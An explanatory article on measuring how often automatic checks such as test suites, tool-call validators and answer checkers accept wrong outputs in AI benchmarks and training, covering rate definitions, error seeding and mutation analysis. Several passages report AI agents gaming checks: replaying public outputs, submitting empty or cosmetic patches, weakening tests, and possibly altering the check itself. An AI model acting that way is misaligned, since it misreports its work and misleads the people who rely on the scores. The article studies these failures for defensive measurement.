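# Measuring how often automatic checks accept wrong outputs

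## What counts as a false acceptance, and the three rates that share the name

An automatic check is a procedure that accepts or rejects an output without a person reading it. For a computer program, the usual check is a test suite, a list of inputs paired with the outputs a correct program should return. Other checks compare a final answer with an answer key, look for required fields in a structured message, verify a program against a formal specification, or confirm that a cited page contains the words quoted from it. AI developers use automatic checks mainly to benchmark and train models. Benchmarks score models by their pass rate, the share of outputs the check accepts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well.

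A false acceptance is a wrong output that passes a check, and a false rejection is a correct output that fails one. Software engineers encountered false acceptances long before language models wrote code. They call a program that passes all its existing tests "plausible" rather than correct, because it may still have bugs. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trace this concern through more than a decade of research on programs that fix other programs.

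To measure how often a check accepts wrong outputs, researchers must decide what makes an output wrong and what to divide the number of accepted wrong outputs by. They have made both decisions differently but have often published the resulting rates under the same name.

### Three wrong outputs that pass

*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a small programming task. The program must read three whole numbers and answer yes if they are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. A correct program sorts the numbers and compares them with that list. An incorrect program only checks whether they add up to 17. It passes the whole existing test suite because no test contains three other numbers with the same total. The input 5, 4, 8 would expose the error.

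In a tool call, a model names a function for other software to run and supplies the values it needs. Suppose a user asks for a meeting with Ana on Tuesday at 15:00, and the model calls the calendar function with a title, a time and Wednesday's date. A validator that only checks that the three required fields are present accepts the call. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built a deliberately weak validator of this sort for toy calendar, email and search tools, and it accepted calls with wrong values and even calls to the wrong tool.

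Citation checks fail in much the same way. Suppose a user asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure in children and gets the answer yes, with a quoted sentence from a trial report stating that blood pressure fell. A citation checker finds the sentence word for word in the report and accepts the answer, even though the trial enrolled only adults.

### Where false acceptances come from

In all of these cases the check tests too little. The test suite has no input that would expose the error, the validator doesn't check the values, and the citation checker doesn't check whether the source supports the claim.

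A check can also test the right property but give the wrong result because the checking program has a bug. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs that score model outputs. One example is a checker for mathematics answers that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference value is 10,000 or larger. One of Ray's deliberately faulty code checkers accepts printed text as proof of a correct result, so a program can pass by printing the expected answer without computing anything. Bugs can also occur in the code that runs the tests and reads their results. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source software. In that audit, repairs to the program that reads the test logs changed the recorded outcome for 79 patches in one subset, even though the tests had not changed. In an older case,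 the software under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the set-up let the patched interpreter help judge its own tests.

Finally, the reference may be wrong. Many checks judge correctness using an answer key or a reference solution, which is a solution supplied with the task and treated as correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises, contain errors. If an answer key lists 42 when the true answer is 41, the check accepts everyone who answers 42 and rejects everyone who answers 41.

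The causes call for different repairs. Adding tests helps where the check examined too little, but it does not fix a faulty log reader. It can also entrench a wrong reference solution, since test writers often run that solution to get the expected outputs for new tests. Gupta and Joshi also list a security weakness as a source of false acceptances. A model with access to the checking environment may be able to alter the check itself. This is best treated as a defect in the checking program's set-up, though adding tests will not fix it either.

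### The two-by-two table

Every output is either correct or wrong, and the check either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible results. The table gives the share of all outputs that falls in each cell. The true success rate, t, is the share of outputs that are correct.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | correct acceptance: t(1 − r) | false rejection: tr |
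| **Output is wrong** | false acceptance: (1 − t)a | correct rejection: (1 − t)(1 − a) |

The false-acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts, or P(accepted | wrong). The false-rejection rate, r, is the share of correct outputs that the check rejects, or P(rejected | correct). Both rates describe how the check behaves on a stated collection of outputs, and computing either one requires knowing which of those outputs are correct.

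Someone who receives only the accepted outputs usually wants to know the wrong share of accepted outputs, w = P(wrong | accepted). Its numerator is the same count of false acceptances used for a, but its denominator is all accepted outputs instead of all wrong outputs.

The two rates connect through the pass rate, p. A share t of the outputs is correct, and the check accepts 1 − r of those. The remaining share, 1 − t, is wrong, and the check accepts a of those. Adding the two accepted groups gives

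p = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

and dividing the accepted wrong outputs by everything accepted gives

w = a(1 − t) / p

provided that the check accepts at least something.

### One check, two solvers

If a check with a = 10% and r = 5% is run on 1,000 outputs from a solver (a model, an agent or a person) that is right 80% of the time, it accepts 760 of the 800 correct outputs and 20 of the 200 wrong ones. The pass rate is 780 out of 1,000, or 78%, and 20 of the 780 accepted outputs are wrong, so w is about 2.6%.

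If the same check is given 1,000 outputs from a solver that is right 20% of the time, it accepts 190 of the 200 correct outputs and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. The pass rate is 27%, and w is 80 out of 270, about 30%. w is higher this time because there were four times as many wrong outputs and far fewer correct ones, not because the check became worse.

| True success rate t | Pass rate p | Wrong share of accepted outputs w |
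|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 78.0% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 27.0% | 29.6% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 66.7% |

So a value of w measured on one solver's outputs does not carry over to another solver, even when the check and the tasks stay the same. If a team finds that only 3% of its accepted outputs are wrong, the low figure may mainly reflect the quality of the solver, not the check. If the team then moves to harder tasks, where the solver succeeds less often, a larger share of the accepted outputs will be wrong even though the check has not changed.

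The pass rate misleads in a less obvious way. The weaker solver's 27% overstates its true 20%, while the stronger solver's 78% slightly understates its true 80%. Rearranging the first formula shows why:

p = a + (1 − a − r)t

Gupta and Joshi use this form for the average reward in training. Here the factor 1 − a − r is 0.85, so a true gap of 60 points between the two solvers shrinks to 51 points in their pass rates. With these rates, the two kinds of error cancel only when the solver is right two thirds of the time. The pass rate then equals the true success rate, but 5% of the accepted outputs are still wrong, and a user can't tell from the pass rate which ones they are.

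This arithmetic assumes that the check catches both solvers' mistakes equally well. If a stronger solver's remaining mistakes are subtler, the check will accept a larger share of them, and a will rise. The formulas still hold, but each solver then needs its own a and r.

### Counting tasks instead of outputs

Some audits report the affected-task share, which is the proportion of tasks on which at least one wrong output is known to pass. This helps benchmark maintainers see how many test suites need repair. It is a poor measure of how many outputs are wrong, because a task with one false acceptance among a thousand outputs counts the same as a task where half of them are wrong.

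A large study of online judges shows how much the false acceptance rate can depend on the denominator. An online judge is a website that sets programming problems and runs each submitted solution against a fixed test suite. In *Who Judges the Judge*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) examined 939 problems and 541,552 solutions that the platform's tests had accepted. They found false acceptances on 43.4% of the problems and 3,440 bugs in total.

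The record for the accompanying dataset, *TrickyBugs* (2023), equates the 3,440 bugs with "false positive solutions". Each bug is therefore one accepted program that turned out to be wrong, rather than a single failed test or a distinct programming fault that several solutions might share. This makes it valid to divide 3,440 by 541,552, which gives a rate of about 0.64%.

The affected-task share is 43.4%, while the known wrong share of accepted outputs is 0.64%. Both figures are right. They differ so much because problems have about 577 solutions on average, and one wrong accepted solution is enough to mark a problem as affected. The wrong programs must also be concentrated in some of the problems. If each accepted solution had an independent 0.64% chance of being wrong, a problem with the average number of solutions would have about a 97% chance of containing at least one wrong solution,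 but 56.6% of the problems showed none.

The 0.64% is a lower bound because of how it was measured. *TrickyBugs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the dataset, describes the method. The team wrote a random input generator for each problem, produced 100 extra inputs, and ran every accepted program on them. Where the programs disagreed, the team took the most common output as correct and checked by hand the cases with less than 95% agreement. This misses bugs that none of the 100 inputs trigger and mistakes that most of the programs share. The team had also excluded 48 problems that allow more than one right answer, because programs can disagree on those without any of them being wrong. New discoveries had levelled off by around 95 inputs, but that shows only that more random inputs of this kind would have found little else.

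The count also changed after publication, when the team removed programs whose errors came from uninitialised variables in C++. This left 3,043 wrong programs on 324 problems in the 2024 version. That paper's abstract gives a total of about 400,000 submissions, but the figures in its description of the data collection add up to about 539,000. The 3,043 programs are 0.76% of the first total and 0.56% of the second.

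The study can't be used to calculate a, the proportion of wrong programs that the tests accept, because it kept only accepted programs and so has no count of the wrong programs that the tests rejected. The tests did look good by the usual measures. For 88.2% of the falsely accepted programs, the test suite had run every line of the code. For 32.5%, it had a perfect mutation score, meaning that it rejected every deliberately altered copy of the program that it should have rejected.

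The affected-task share also depends on how hard someone searches for wrong outputs that pass. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker tried to construct wrong patches that would pass the tests on a sample of SWE-bench tasks. It succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks with one attempt at each and on 28.5% when it could keep trying against the same test suites. If the search effort isn't reported, a low share may reflect either sound tests or a short search.

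### "False positive rate" in published work

Most researchers who measure false acceptance call the result a false positive rate, but they use different denominators. Gupta and Joshi and Ray all divide by the number of incorrect outputs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does the same, defining the rate as "the fraction of incorrect solutions that pass all tests". Chambon, Zheng and colleagues lowered the average rate from 8.27% to 2.11% by adding tests to a set of competition problems.

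*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) uses the same name for a different quantity. To train and test AlphaCode, a code-writing system, the team assembled a collection of competition problems called CodeContests. The paper reports a false positive rate of 62% for the collection with its original tests, and 4% after the team added generated tests and dropped problems with too few tests. These percentages are values of w. The team picked 50 problems that its model had solved, read one passing program for each, and counted the wrong ones. This count leaves out wrong programs that the tests rejected, so the 4% is not comparable to a rate calculated in Ray's way.

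The 62% also shows how large w can become even when a check rejects nearly every wrong program. The model was small and had up to a million attempts at each problem. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand was correct and that the check never rejected a correct one. If the check accepted only 0.16% of the wrong programs, w would be 62%. The real proportion of correct attempts surely varied between problems, but when a weak solver makes a great many attempts, most of the accepted programs can be wrong even if the check accepts very few of the wrong ones.

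Other papers narrow the denominator further. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 1.85%, or 4 wrong patches out of 216. These 216 patches passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, so the figure is w for only the doubtful part of the accepted outputs. Including the accepted patches identical to the reference would lower w if those patches are correct.

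Even the word "positive" changes meaning between papers. *Codehacks* (2025), describing the online-judge study, calls the wrongly accepted programs "false negatives". This fits if a test is treated as a bug detector, because a missed bug is then a negative result that should have been positive. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), where AI auditors search code for defects, a false positive is an auditor's warning about code that had passed its tests. It is safest to ignore the name of any such figure and find the two counts used to calculate it.

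### Wrong by which standard

These rates are meaningless until "wrong" is defined. At least three standards are in use, and an output can easily meet one and fail another. A software patch may meet the request by doing what the bug report asked, yet not match the reference because it behaves differently from the developers' own fix on some input that nobody mentioned. It may also be unfit for use because it is too clumsy for any maintainer to want. This last standard is the closest to the one METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, applied when it asked maintainers to review patches that had passed their tests.

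The false acceptance rate depends on what counts as wrong. In the AlphaCode figures, the 4% for CodeContests counts only programs that give wrong answers. Also counting programs that give right answers too slowly for the problem's time limit raises the figure to 46% on the same 50 programs. Someone who wants a correct algorithm would use the lower figure, while a contestant facing the time limit would need the higher one. Gupta and Joshi make a similar point about mathematics: if the aim is valid reasoning, accepting a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance.

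A larger test suite can reject correct outputs, so using it to count false acceptances can inflate the count. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and collected the outputs that passed those tests but failed a much larger set of about a hundred. There were 2,821, all of them false acceptances by the standard of the larger set. Zhang then audited them under written rules, with a person judging each disputed output against the stated requirement, and found that 47.57% were wrong, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. Much of the rest came from quirks of the larger test set, whose bug tracker records wrong reference solutions on individual tasks. Relying on the larger tests alone would have roughly doubled the false-acceptance count.

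Requiring a match with the reference can also be too strict. Wu and colleagues report that 45 of the 177 patches that reviewers in one study judged correct differed in their text from the developers' own patches, so a rule requiring identical code would have rejected about a quarter of them. Comparing behaviour is fairer but can leave some cases undecided. Wu and colleagues also describe an audit of 877 patches that had passed their tests on SWE-bench. Running the projects' full set of developer tests showed that 68 were wrong, while generated inputs revealed 260 that behaved differently from the reference. Reviewers examined 77 of those 260 and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain, often because the task didn't specify the right behaviour. The share of wrong patches in that sample is 29% if the uncertain ones count as correct and 95% if they count as wrong.

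## Feeding the check outputs known to be wrong

The most direct way to measure the false-acceptance rate, a, is to collect outputs known to be wrong, run the check on them and calculate the share it accepts. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write down the standard of correctness before running the check, so that its decisions can't influence the labels.
2. Build a set of wrong outputs and record what kind of error each one contains.
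3. Add correct outputs as controls, including some in unusual but valid forms. Without controls, a check that rejects everything gets a perfect score.
4. Run the check exactly as it runs in normal use. For each output, record whether the check managed to read it as well as whether it accepted it.
5. Count the acceptances separately for each kind of error, and count the rejected controls.

Separate counts are necessary because the overall rate is a weighted average. If errors of kind k make up a share qₖ of the wrong outputs, and the check accepts a share aₖ of them, then

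a = q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + q₃a₃ + …

The measured rate depends on the mix of errors in the set, which is chosen by the person who builds it. Suppose a validator accepts every tool call with a wrong date and rejects every call with a missing field. A set with nine wrong dates for each missing field gives an acceptance rate of 90%, and the reverse mix gives 10%. Neither figure predicts how often the validator will accept a particular model's mistakes unless the model makes those mistakes in the same proportions.

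### Submissions that do no work

The easiest wrong output to produce is an empty answer or an unchanged file, which nobody has to judge because it is wrong on any task that requires work. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested empty responses on τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer requests. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on the model GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these requests, but the benchmark also accepted an empty response.

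Whether these passes are false acceptances depends on what counts as correct. An empty response rightly leaves the ticket unchanged, so it is correct if only the booking matters, but wrong if the agent must also recognise the rule and explain it to the customer. Zhu and colleagues class the problem as a flaw in the tasks, because an agent can succeed without knowing anything about airline tickets. Either way, a score of 35% is hard to interpret without the 38% for comparison. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them.

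The Agentic Benchmark Checklist suggests other submissions that take almost no effort to make. If a check looks for the reference answer anywhere in the response, testers can submit a list of every possible answer, or a sentence that puts "not" before the correct answer. If there are few possible answers, they can submit random guesses.

Researchers can also use trivial submissions to filter tasks as they build them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, gave agents public examples of inputs and outputs from scientific software and asked them to write a program that behaves the same way on hidden inputs. Before accepting a task, the team tried to pass it by replaying outputs from the public examples. One strategy always returned the most common public output, another returned the output for the most similar public input,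 and a third returned the public output closest to the hidden answer. The team kept only tasks on which all three failed, which left 3,000. Without this filter, they would have had 3,252 tasks, 6.8% of them solvable by replay.

Real agents do submit work of this kind. Li and colleagues examined 2,781 workspaces left by the model Qwen3.8-Max and found 1,591 programs that returned identical outputs for different hidden inputs, and 75 that replayed a public output. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, used two language models to search all 1,393 runs of seven agents for similar behaviour, including empty or cosmetic patches, weakened tests and new tests that would pass whatever the code did. Five of the agents had rates of 1.5% or less. The paper treats the pass rates of the other two, Qwen3 (22.1%) and Gemini 3.1 (31.7%), as looser upper bounds on the tasks actually completed.

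A check that rejects every empty submission has passed only an easy test. To learn whether it catches a plausible mistake, testers need wrong outputs that look much more like correct ones.

### Altered answers, tool calls and programs

One way to get outputs known to be wrong is to start with a simple task and introduce a specific error. Ray used this method to test three kinds of checker, with a deliberately faulty version and a stricter version of each. The table gives the number of outputs in each run and each faulty checker's average false-acceptance rate over ten runs. JSON is a text format for structured data.

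| Checker | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 120 | 80 | 83.2% |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 0 | 86.9% |
| Code | 100 | 0 | 55.7% |

The stricter versions accepted none of the wrong outputs. Ray gives a 95% interval of 82.4% to 84.1% for the mathematics checker. The interval is narrow because it covers only the variation between runs that drew their cases from the same pool. It does not measure how often a model would make these mistakes.

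Ray also added the stricter rules one at a time. For tool calls, the number of wrong outputs accepted fell as follows:

| Rules applied | Accepted out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields present | 437 |
| Also: correct tool name | 374 |
| Also: correct argument values | 187 |
| Also: no extra fields | 124 |
| Also: no duplicate fields | 62 |
| Also: nothing outside the JSON object | 0 |

Ray lists eight kinds of alteration for tool calls, and an even split of 500 cases would give 62.5 of each. Every count in the table is close to a multiple of 62.5. The starting rate was therefore probably 87% because the checker accepted every case in seven of the groups and none in the eighth. If half of the cases had come from the group it rejected, the same checker would have accepted about 50%.

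The mathematics checker originally took the first number it found as the answer, and it accepted 100 of the 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28. Adding a rule against contradictory final answers made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance then reduced the number to zero. For code, refusing to count printed text as a result cut the acceptances from 55 to 26 out of 100, and hidden tests removed the rest. Checks on function names and running time were added after that, when no wrong outputs were still being accepted. The rules that made no difference may still be useful, because earlier rules may have already rejected the outputs they would catch. Adding each rule separately to the original checker would show what it catches.

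The tool-call and code sets in this experiment contained no correct outputs as controls, so the results can't show whether the stricter checkers also reject good work. Without such controls, a checker can get a perfect score without ever applying its rules. In Ray's trial of existing open-source software, the validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it had failed to parse any of them. Ray noticed this only by recording parsing separately from acceptance.

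The trial also included two mathematics checkers, for which Ray did have controls. Both accepted all 40 correct answers. The one built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong answers, while the other, math-verify, accepted 10. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text but not in the final-answer form that Ray required, so someone who cared only about the value might not call them wrong.

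Testers can raise the measured rate by keeping the wrong outputs that fool the check. Ray took wrong outputs that fooled a faulty checker but not its stricter version, altered them further and ran them again. After one round, every case in all three groups fooled the faulty checker. This shows that the weaknesses are easy to exploit, but a set selected this way doesn't measure how often the checker accepts ordinary mistakes.

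### Calibrating a checker for scientific outputs

Li and colleagues used altered outputs on a much larger scale to calibrate the checker for their scientific tasks. The checker compares categories exactly, numbers within a tolerance, and three-dimensional shapes by geometric methods. The team made 35,873 test cases from the reference outputs, including 7,065 that should pass and 28,808 that should fail.

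Some wrong outputs had one value changed deep inside a data structure, or every number shifted. Others were correct outputs for a different hidden input. The largest group apart from the controls had 9,901 cases. To make these, the team replaced one input value with the value from a public example and reran the reference software. The results were realistic outputs for the wrong input, like those of a program that ignored the value it was given. For shapes, the team deformed part of the surface, deleted facets or changed the scale. After calibration, the checker accepted all 7,065 valid cases and rejected all 28,808 invalid ones.

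To test the numerical tolerance, the team changed one number in each of 2,315 outputs by various multiples of the allowed difference. The checker accepted every change of 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99 times the tolerance and rejected every change of 1.01, 1.1, 2 or 10 times. This confirms that the checker applies its tolerance correctly, but not that the tolerance is the right size for the science, because the team used that same tolerance to decide which cases were valid.

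A perfect score is also stronger evidence when it comes from more cases. For each kind of error, the team gave a Wilson lower bound, a 95% confidence limit that remains usable when every case has the same result. All 120 shapes taken from the wrong scenario were rejected, so the lower bound on the rejection rate is about 97%. For the 9,901 cases with an ignored input, it is about 99.96%. Both calculations assume the cases are independent, although many came from the same 500 workflows and went through the same comparison rules.

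The team had also used these cases to improve the checker, so the perfect score was partly a result of the tuning. They then froze the checker and built 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks.

| New cases | Number | Mistakes by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong structured outputs | 752 | 2 accepted |
| Wrong shapes | 48 | 1 accepted |
| Correct structured outputs | 376 | 0 rejected |
| Correct shapes | 24 | 6 rejected |

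Overall, the checker accepted 3 of 800 wrong outputs (0.38%) and rejected 6 of 400 correct ones (1.5%). All six false rejections were shapes that described the right surface with a different mesh of facets. They made up a quarter of the correct shapes, a serious problem that is not apparent from the overall rate. Two of the three false acceptances were values from circuit simulations that were off by one unit but still within the tolerance. The earlier tolerance test could not have exposed these errors because it would have labelled the values valid.

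Finally, two people judged 200 of the new cases without seeing the labels or the checker's decisions, then settled their disagreements. By their judgement, the checker accepted 2 of 100 wrong outputs and rejected 2 of 100 correct ones. The original labels differed from theirs on 4 of the 200 cases. If a checker's true error rate is below 1%, a 2% labelling error rate is enough to make the measured rate unreliable.

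### Real failed attempts

Altered outputs contain only errors that somebody thought of, and a check may catch those more easily than the mistakes models actually make. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares the two directly. In the system it studied, a model answers a question by writing a database query, and a confidence score determines whether the answer reaches the user. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, with 60 examples of each. When an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to match the new data, so that no mismatch would reveal the error.

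The score held back every planted error that its fixed rules covered and, depending on the kind of error, 70% to 90% of those that required a language model's judgement. It held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced on its own. Its false-acceptance rate was therefore between zero and 30% on planted errors and about 56% on real ones. The score had also held back between a third and two fifths of the answers used for the planted errors before anyone altered them, so some of the apparent detection was general strictness.

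Researchers can ask a model for wrong outputs instead of altering correct ones themselves. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o for partly incorrect programs and ran them on a large set of tests. For each problem they picked five programs, including a correct one, that passed roughly 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the tests. With programs chosen this way, researchers can measure how acceptance changes with the severity of the error. But few of these programs fail just one test in several hundred, the kind that a weak test suite is especially likely to accept.

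Programming contests provide many real failed attempts, but most repeat a few common mistakes. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, built a benchmark, TC-Bench, that removes this repetition. They represented each wrong program as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every official test it failed, so programs that fail the same tests have identical rows. They removed programs that failed more than 80% of the tests. For each problem, they then selected the largest set of rows in which none is a combination of the others, choosing rows that overlapped as little as possible. The final benchmark has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems.

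The team then had 13 language models write test suites by five different methods. They kept only the tests that all programs in a sample of eight correct ones passed. The best combination of model and method rejected 63% of the wrong programs on average, so its false-acceptance rate was about 37%.

The choice of wrong programs greatly affected this figure. On 100 of the problems, Luo and colleagues compared TC-Bench with the full, unfiltered collection of wrong programs. One method's false-acceptance rate was close to zero on the full collection but just under 50% on TC-Bench.

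TC-Bench is better for comparing test suites, because a suite can't score well just by catching the same common error thousands of times. It is worse for estimating what share of wrong outputs will pass in normal use, because some errors occur there much more often than others. For that estimate, the set should contain the solver's own mistakes in their natural proportions. The unfiltered collection instead contains human contestants' mistakes in their natural proportions.

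The labels also have to come from something other than the check being measured. If a team collects only attempts that its own test suite has rejected, the suite's false-acceptance rate on them will be zero. Likewise, TC-Bench can't measure the false-acceptance rate of the official contest tests, because those tests supplied its labels.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, labelled programs written by three language models and by people as correct or wrong, using verdicts from contest sites and official tests. They compared their generated tests, HardTests, with the tests from CodeContests and from TACO, another collection of programming problems. They reported precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, so w is 100% minus precision. The averages in the table weight four difficulty levels equally.

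| Wrong share of accepted programs (w) | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, average | 39.0% | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest problems | 82.2% | 89.2% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o, average | 12.3% | 15.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o, hardest problems | 36.7% | 42.3% | 17.6% |
| Human submissions, average | 18.5% | 22.1% | 20.9% |

As expected, the weaker model has a much higher w with every test suite. HardTests does best on programs written by models but slightly worse than TACO on those written by people. Of the models' wrong programs, 30.0% failed by running too slowly, compared with 14.9% of the human ones. He et al. suggest that this explains the difference, because HardTests includes large inputs that expose slow programs.

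Converting these figures to false-acceptance rates requires the true success rate and the false-rejection rate:

a = (1 − r) × t/(1 − t) × w/(1 − w)

On the hardest problems, the CodeContests tests accepted all of the smaller model's correct programs (r = 0), but 89.2% of the programs they accepted were wrong (w). If 2% of the model's attempts were correct, the tests would have accepted about 17% of its wrong programs (a). If only 0.5% were correct, they would have accepted about 4% of the wrong ones.

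He and colleagues also state that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, an older collection, are wrong. They describe 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests as correct but too slow, although the 46% in the AlphaCode paper also includes the wrong programs.

### Planting errors among accepted outputs

Known-wrong outputs can also help estimate how many errors reviewers miss. Before people review a batch of outputs that a check has accepted, an organiser secretly adds some wrong outputs that the same check also accepts. The share of these that the reviewers find indicates what share of the other errors they are likely to find.

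The method comes from software testing, where it is called error seeding. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) attributes it to Mills, who inserted known errors into a program at random and counted how many inserted and original errors testing found. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) compares it to estimating the number of fish in a lake. If people tag 1,000 fish and later catch 50 tagged and 300 untagged ones, the lake probably has about 6,000 untagged fish.

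Let S be the number of planted errors and N the unknown number of natural ones. If reviewers find D_S of the planted errors and D_N of the natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, then D_S/S should be close to D_N/N. This gives

N ≈ D_N × S / D_S

Suppose an organiser plants 40 wrong outputs among 1,000 accepted ones. The reviewers catch 30 of the planted errors and 45 natural errors. They found three quarters of the planted errors, so the 45 are probably about three quarters of the natural ones. The estimate is therefore 45 × 40 / 30 = 60 natural errors, of which 15 remain undiscovered. Dividing 60 by the original 1,000 outputs gives w = 6%. Without the planted errors, the reviewers would have reported 4.5%.

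Someone has to confirm that the 45 natural errors are real. If 9 are false alarms, the estimate falls to 36 × 40 / 30 = 48, or 4.8%.

A bigger problem arises when planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. Mills's estimate is then too low. It equals the true number of natural errors multiplied by the natural catch rate and divided by the planted catch rate. In the example, the reviewers caught 75% of the planted errors and found 45 natural ones. The table shows how many natural errors there would be in total if those 45 had been found at lower catch rates.

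| Share of natural errors caught | Actual natural errors | Actual w | Mills's estimate of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60 | 6% | 6% |
| 60% | 75 | 7.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 90 | 9% | 6% |
| 25% | 180 | 18% | 6% |

The review results look identical in all four cases, so the organiser couldn't tell from them whether the estimate is biased. Planting more errors of the same kind would reduce the random variation in the estimate, for which Duran and Wiorkowski worked out confidence limits, but it wouldn't remove the bias.

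*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested how well planted errors imitate natural ones. The researchers took 17 independently written versions of the same program and made 408 copies, each with one planted error. Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which supports the idea that the two kinds can be about equally difficult overall. But errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one. Such corrections are less likely when each planted error is a separate output.

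More recent studies of AI systems that review scientific papers have found that planted errors are too easy to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models caught the first set so easily that it was useless as a benchmark, so the researchers made subtler errors, partly by deleting important text. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every review system tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had written into papers. These results may not carry over to human reviewers, but planted errors that are too easy to catch make w look too small. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise report that estimates of this general type understate the number of remaining faults, because software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions.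 They improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience.

An organiser can reduce the bias by planting real false acceptances from earlier audits, keeping roughly the same mix of error types. These look natural because a model produced them during ordinary work. But auditors have already found these errors, so they may be easier to spot than errors nobody has found.

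## Testing a test suite with deliberately altered programs

People have to think up planted errors one at a time, but software can put thousands of small errors into a program. Software engineers use such errors to test their test suites, a method they call mutation analysis. It has six steps.

1. Start with a correct program, usually the reference solution, and confirm that it passes the whole test suite.
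2. Apply a set of change rules, also called mutation operators. Each application makes one small alteration and produces one mutant. Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2024), in *LLMorpheus*, list the usual rules: replace a constant, replace an operator, modify the condition of a branch, or delete a statement.
3. Discard mutants that don't compile and mutants that duplicate others.
4. Run the suite on each remaining mutant. The suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails.
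5. Set aside equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program.
6. Divide the number of mutants caught by the number of non-equivalent mutants. The result is the mutation score.

One minus the mutation score is the share of these wrong programs that the suite accepts. This is the suite's false-acceptance rate for the mutants, and it doesn't measure how often the suite accepts a model's own mistakes.

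A wrong mutant can pass because no test runs the altered line, because a test runs it but the alteration doesn't change any value on that input, or because a value changes but no test checks the result. More inputs can help with the first two problems, but the third needs a test that checks more of what the program does.

### A worked example

Suppose a program must decide whether a whole number x is at least 18. The correct program is x >= 18. The suite's two tests check that the program answers no for x = 10 and yes for x = 30.

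| Mutant | Answer at x = 10 | Answer at x = 30 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 18 | no | yes | accepted |
| x >= 19 | no | yes | accepted |
| x >= 0 | yes | yes | caught |
| x == 18 | no | no | caught |
| not (x < 18) | no | yes | accepted, but equivalent |

The last mutant gives the same answer as the original for every whole number, so no test should reject it. The other four mutants are wrong, and the suite catches two of them, so the mutation score and the false-acceptance rate for these mutants are both 50%. Counting the equivalent mutant would lower the score to two out of five, or 40%.

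For whole numbers, the mutants x > 18 and x >= 19 are the same fault, since both are wrong only at 18, but the calculation counts it twice. Counting it once leaves three wrong programs, of which the suite catches two, so the false-acceptance rate drops from 50% to 33% although the tests haven't changed. If x could be a fraction, the two mutants would give different answers at 18.5, and both should be counted.

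Adding a test at x = 18 catches this fault and raises the score to 100%. The three tests would still accept a program that returns yes only from 18 to 65, and a model might add an upper age limit like this. None of the mutants in the example has an extra condition, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the tests catch that kind of mistake.

### The two founding assumptions

Mutation analysis rests on two assumptions about mistakes in programs. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that someone who understands the task writes a program that is correct or close to a correct one. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch simple errors also tend to catch much more complex ones. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) presented the coupling effect as a way to save work during testing.

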